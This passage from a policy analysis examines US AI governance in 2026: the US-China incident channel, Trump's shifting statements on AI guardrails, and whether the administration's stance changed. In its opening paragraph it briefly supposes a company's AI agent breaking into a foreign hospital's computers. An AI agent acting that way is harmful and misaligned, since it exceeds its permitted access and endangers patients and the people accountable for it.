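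The two versions are nearly the same apart from the name. Neither defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or mentions Bessent's protocol. A known point of contact is still useful, because officials in Washington would at least know whom to call if an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. The United States has promised China, its main rival, the kind of contact that would have helped Australia, a US ally, in June.

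ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also reports that the two governments promised faster work on military crisis communications. In ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), experts discuss the meeting, which launched the AI dialogue but left competition over technology unresolved. Trump played down the agreement within a week. Rugaber and colleagues quote him as saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

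Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety. The phrase would be important in an official text, but so far it comes from a news aggregator, which also reports that the two men did not agree on a definition of superintelligence. It is therefore weak evidence of any new limit.

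The United States also holds the G20 presidency this year and is due to host the leaders' summit in Florida in mid-December. It chose deregulation, energy and new technologies as its themes, which makes common G20 rules on AI unlikely before Britain takes over in 2027.

### What Trump said in the autumn

Trump's public statements on AI limits changed from week to week:

- 13 September: a day after Amodei called for slower development, Trump told reporters in Ireland, "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that." Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, note that he gave no specifics and put keeping ahead of China first.
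- 14 September: he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Boak (2026), in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, reports. The Associated Press also reported that he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".
- 29 September: he promised at the launch of a government chatbot never to "stifle" AI. Later that day he announced the accord with the companies.
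- 4 October: he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner.
- Early November: "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards, but did not want rules to put America in "a deep second position" behind China.
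- 19 November: hours before he met Xi, he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) carries the remarks.

Trump was wrong when he told CBS that China had no such restrictions. Since 2023, China has required many companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer a chatbot to the public. Those rules are mostly about what chatbots may say, so they do little to prevent an AI-designed weapon. But they show that a country can require approval before release and still have the world's second-strongest AI industry.

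### Did the position change?

The best evidence for a change in the administration's approach comes from June rather than the autumn. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls Executive Order 14409 "a marked change" from Trump's largely hands-off approach. The same month, the administration stopped foreigners from using two commercial models, which no American government had done before. By then the NSA also had orders to measure one of the "speculative risks" that Kratsios had complained about in New Delhi in February. By the end of September the administration was asking companies for outside audits and talking to China about incidents.

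That is a real change in policy but a smaller change in the administration's views, because it had already ordered evaluations of such dangers in its 2025 Action Plan. The new models were also much better at hacking, so officials could tighten the policy while keeping the principle that security risks justify some control.

Taken alone, Trump's statements look more like changes of tone. They vary more with the audience than over time. He was most dismissive on social media, just after Amodei's essay, and most accommodating in a television interview for the American public. He did not move steadily from hostility to openness, because he mentioned guardrails favourably the day before he ruled out any guardrail except himself, and he opposed robust regulation less than two weeks after the CBS interview.

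He had political reasons to sound accommodating. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said slowing development would be good. AI executives and investors were also among the largest individual donors to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, which gave him a reason to prefer voluntary promises. Neither fact proves a motive, and a wish to sound accommodating could not explain the June measures, which came before most of these statements and caused a large American company to lose business.

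In a third reading, the administration has consistently held that the United States may limit AI but nobody else may limit American AI. This reading fits the most evidence, including the vote against the UN Scientific Panel, the export controls, the absence from the Paris Call and the signature on the non-binding New Delhi Declaration. It also fits Trump's attack on a "globalist scheme" at the UN two days before he agreed on the incident channel with Xi. That channel involves another government, but no third party can inspect or overrule either side.

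This reading is weak because almost anything the United States does alone would fit it. A preference for national over international authority also wouldn't explain why the administration objects to strict national law. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", without an exception for Congress, and his administration has fought state laws before any federal replacement exists. It has most consistently protected the president's freedom to decide case by case.

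The third reading is therefore right about global governance, because nothing published since February suggests that the American position has changed. Domestic practice did change in June, and the autumn statements are a poor guide to how far that change will go. Kratsios and Trump also differ somewhat on what should replace international rules. In New Delhi, Kratsios wanted Congress to create a framework that companies could rely on for years. The current review of frontier models depends on an executive order that the next president could revoke on the first day in office, and on terms that the public cannot read.
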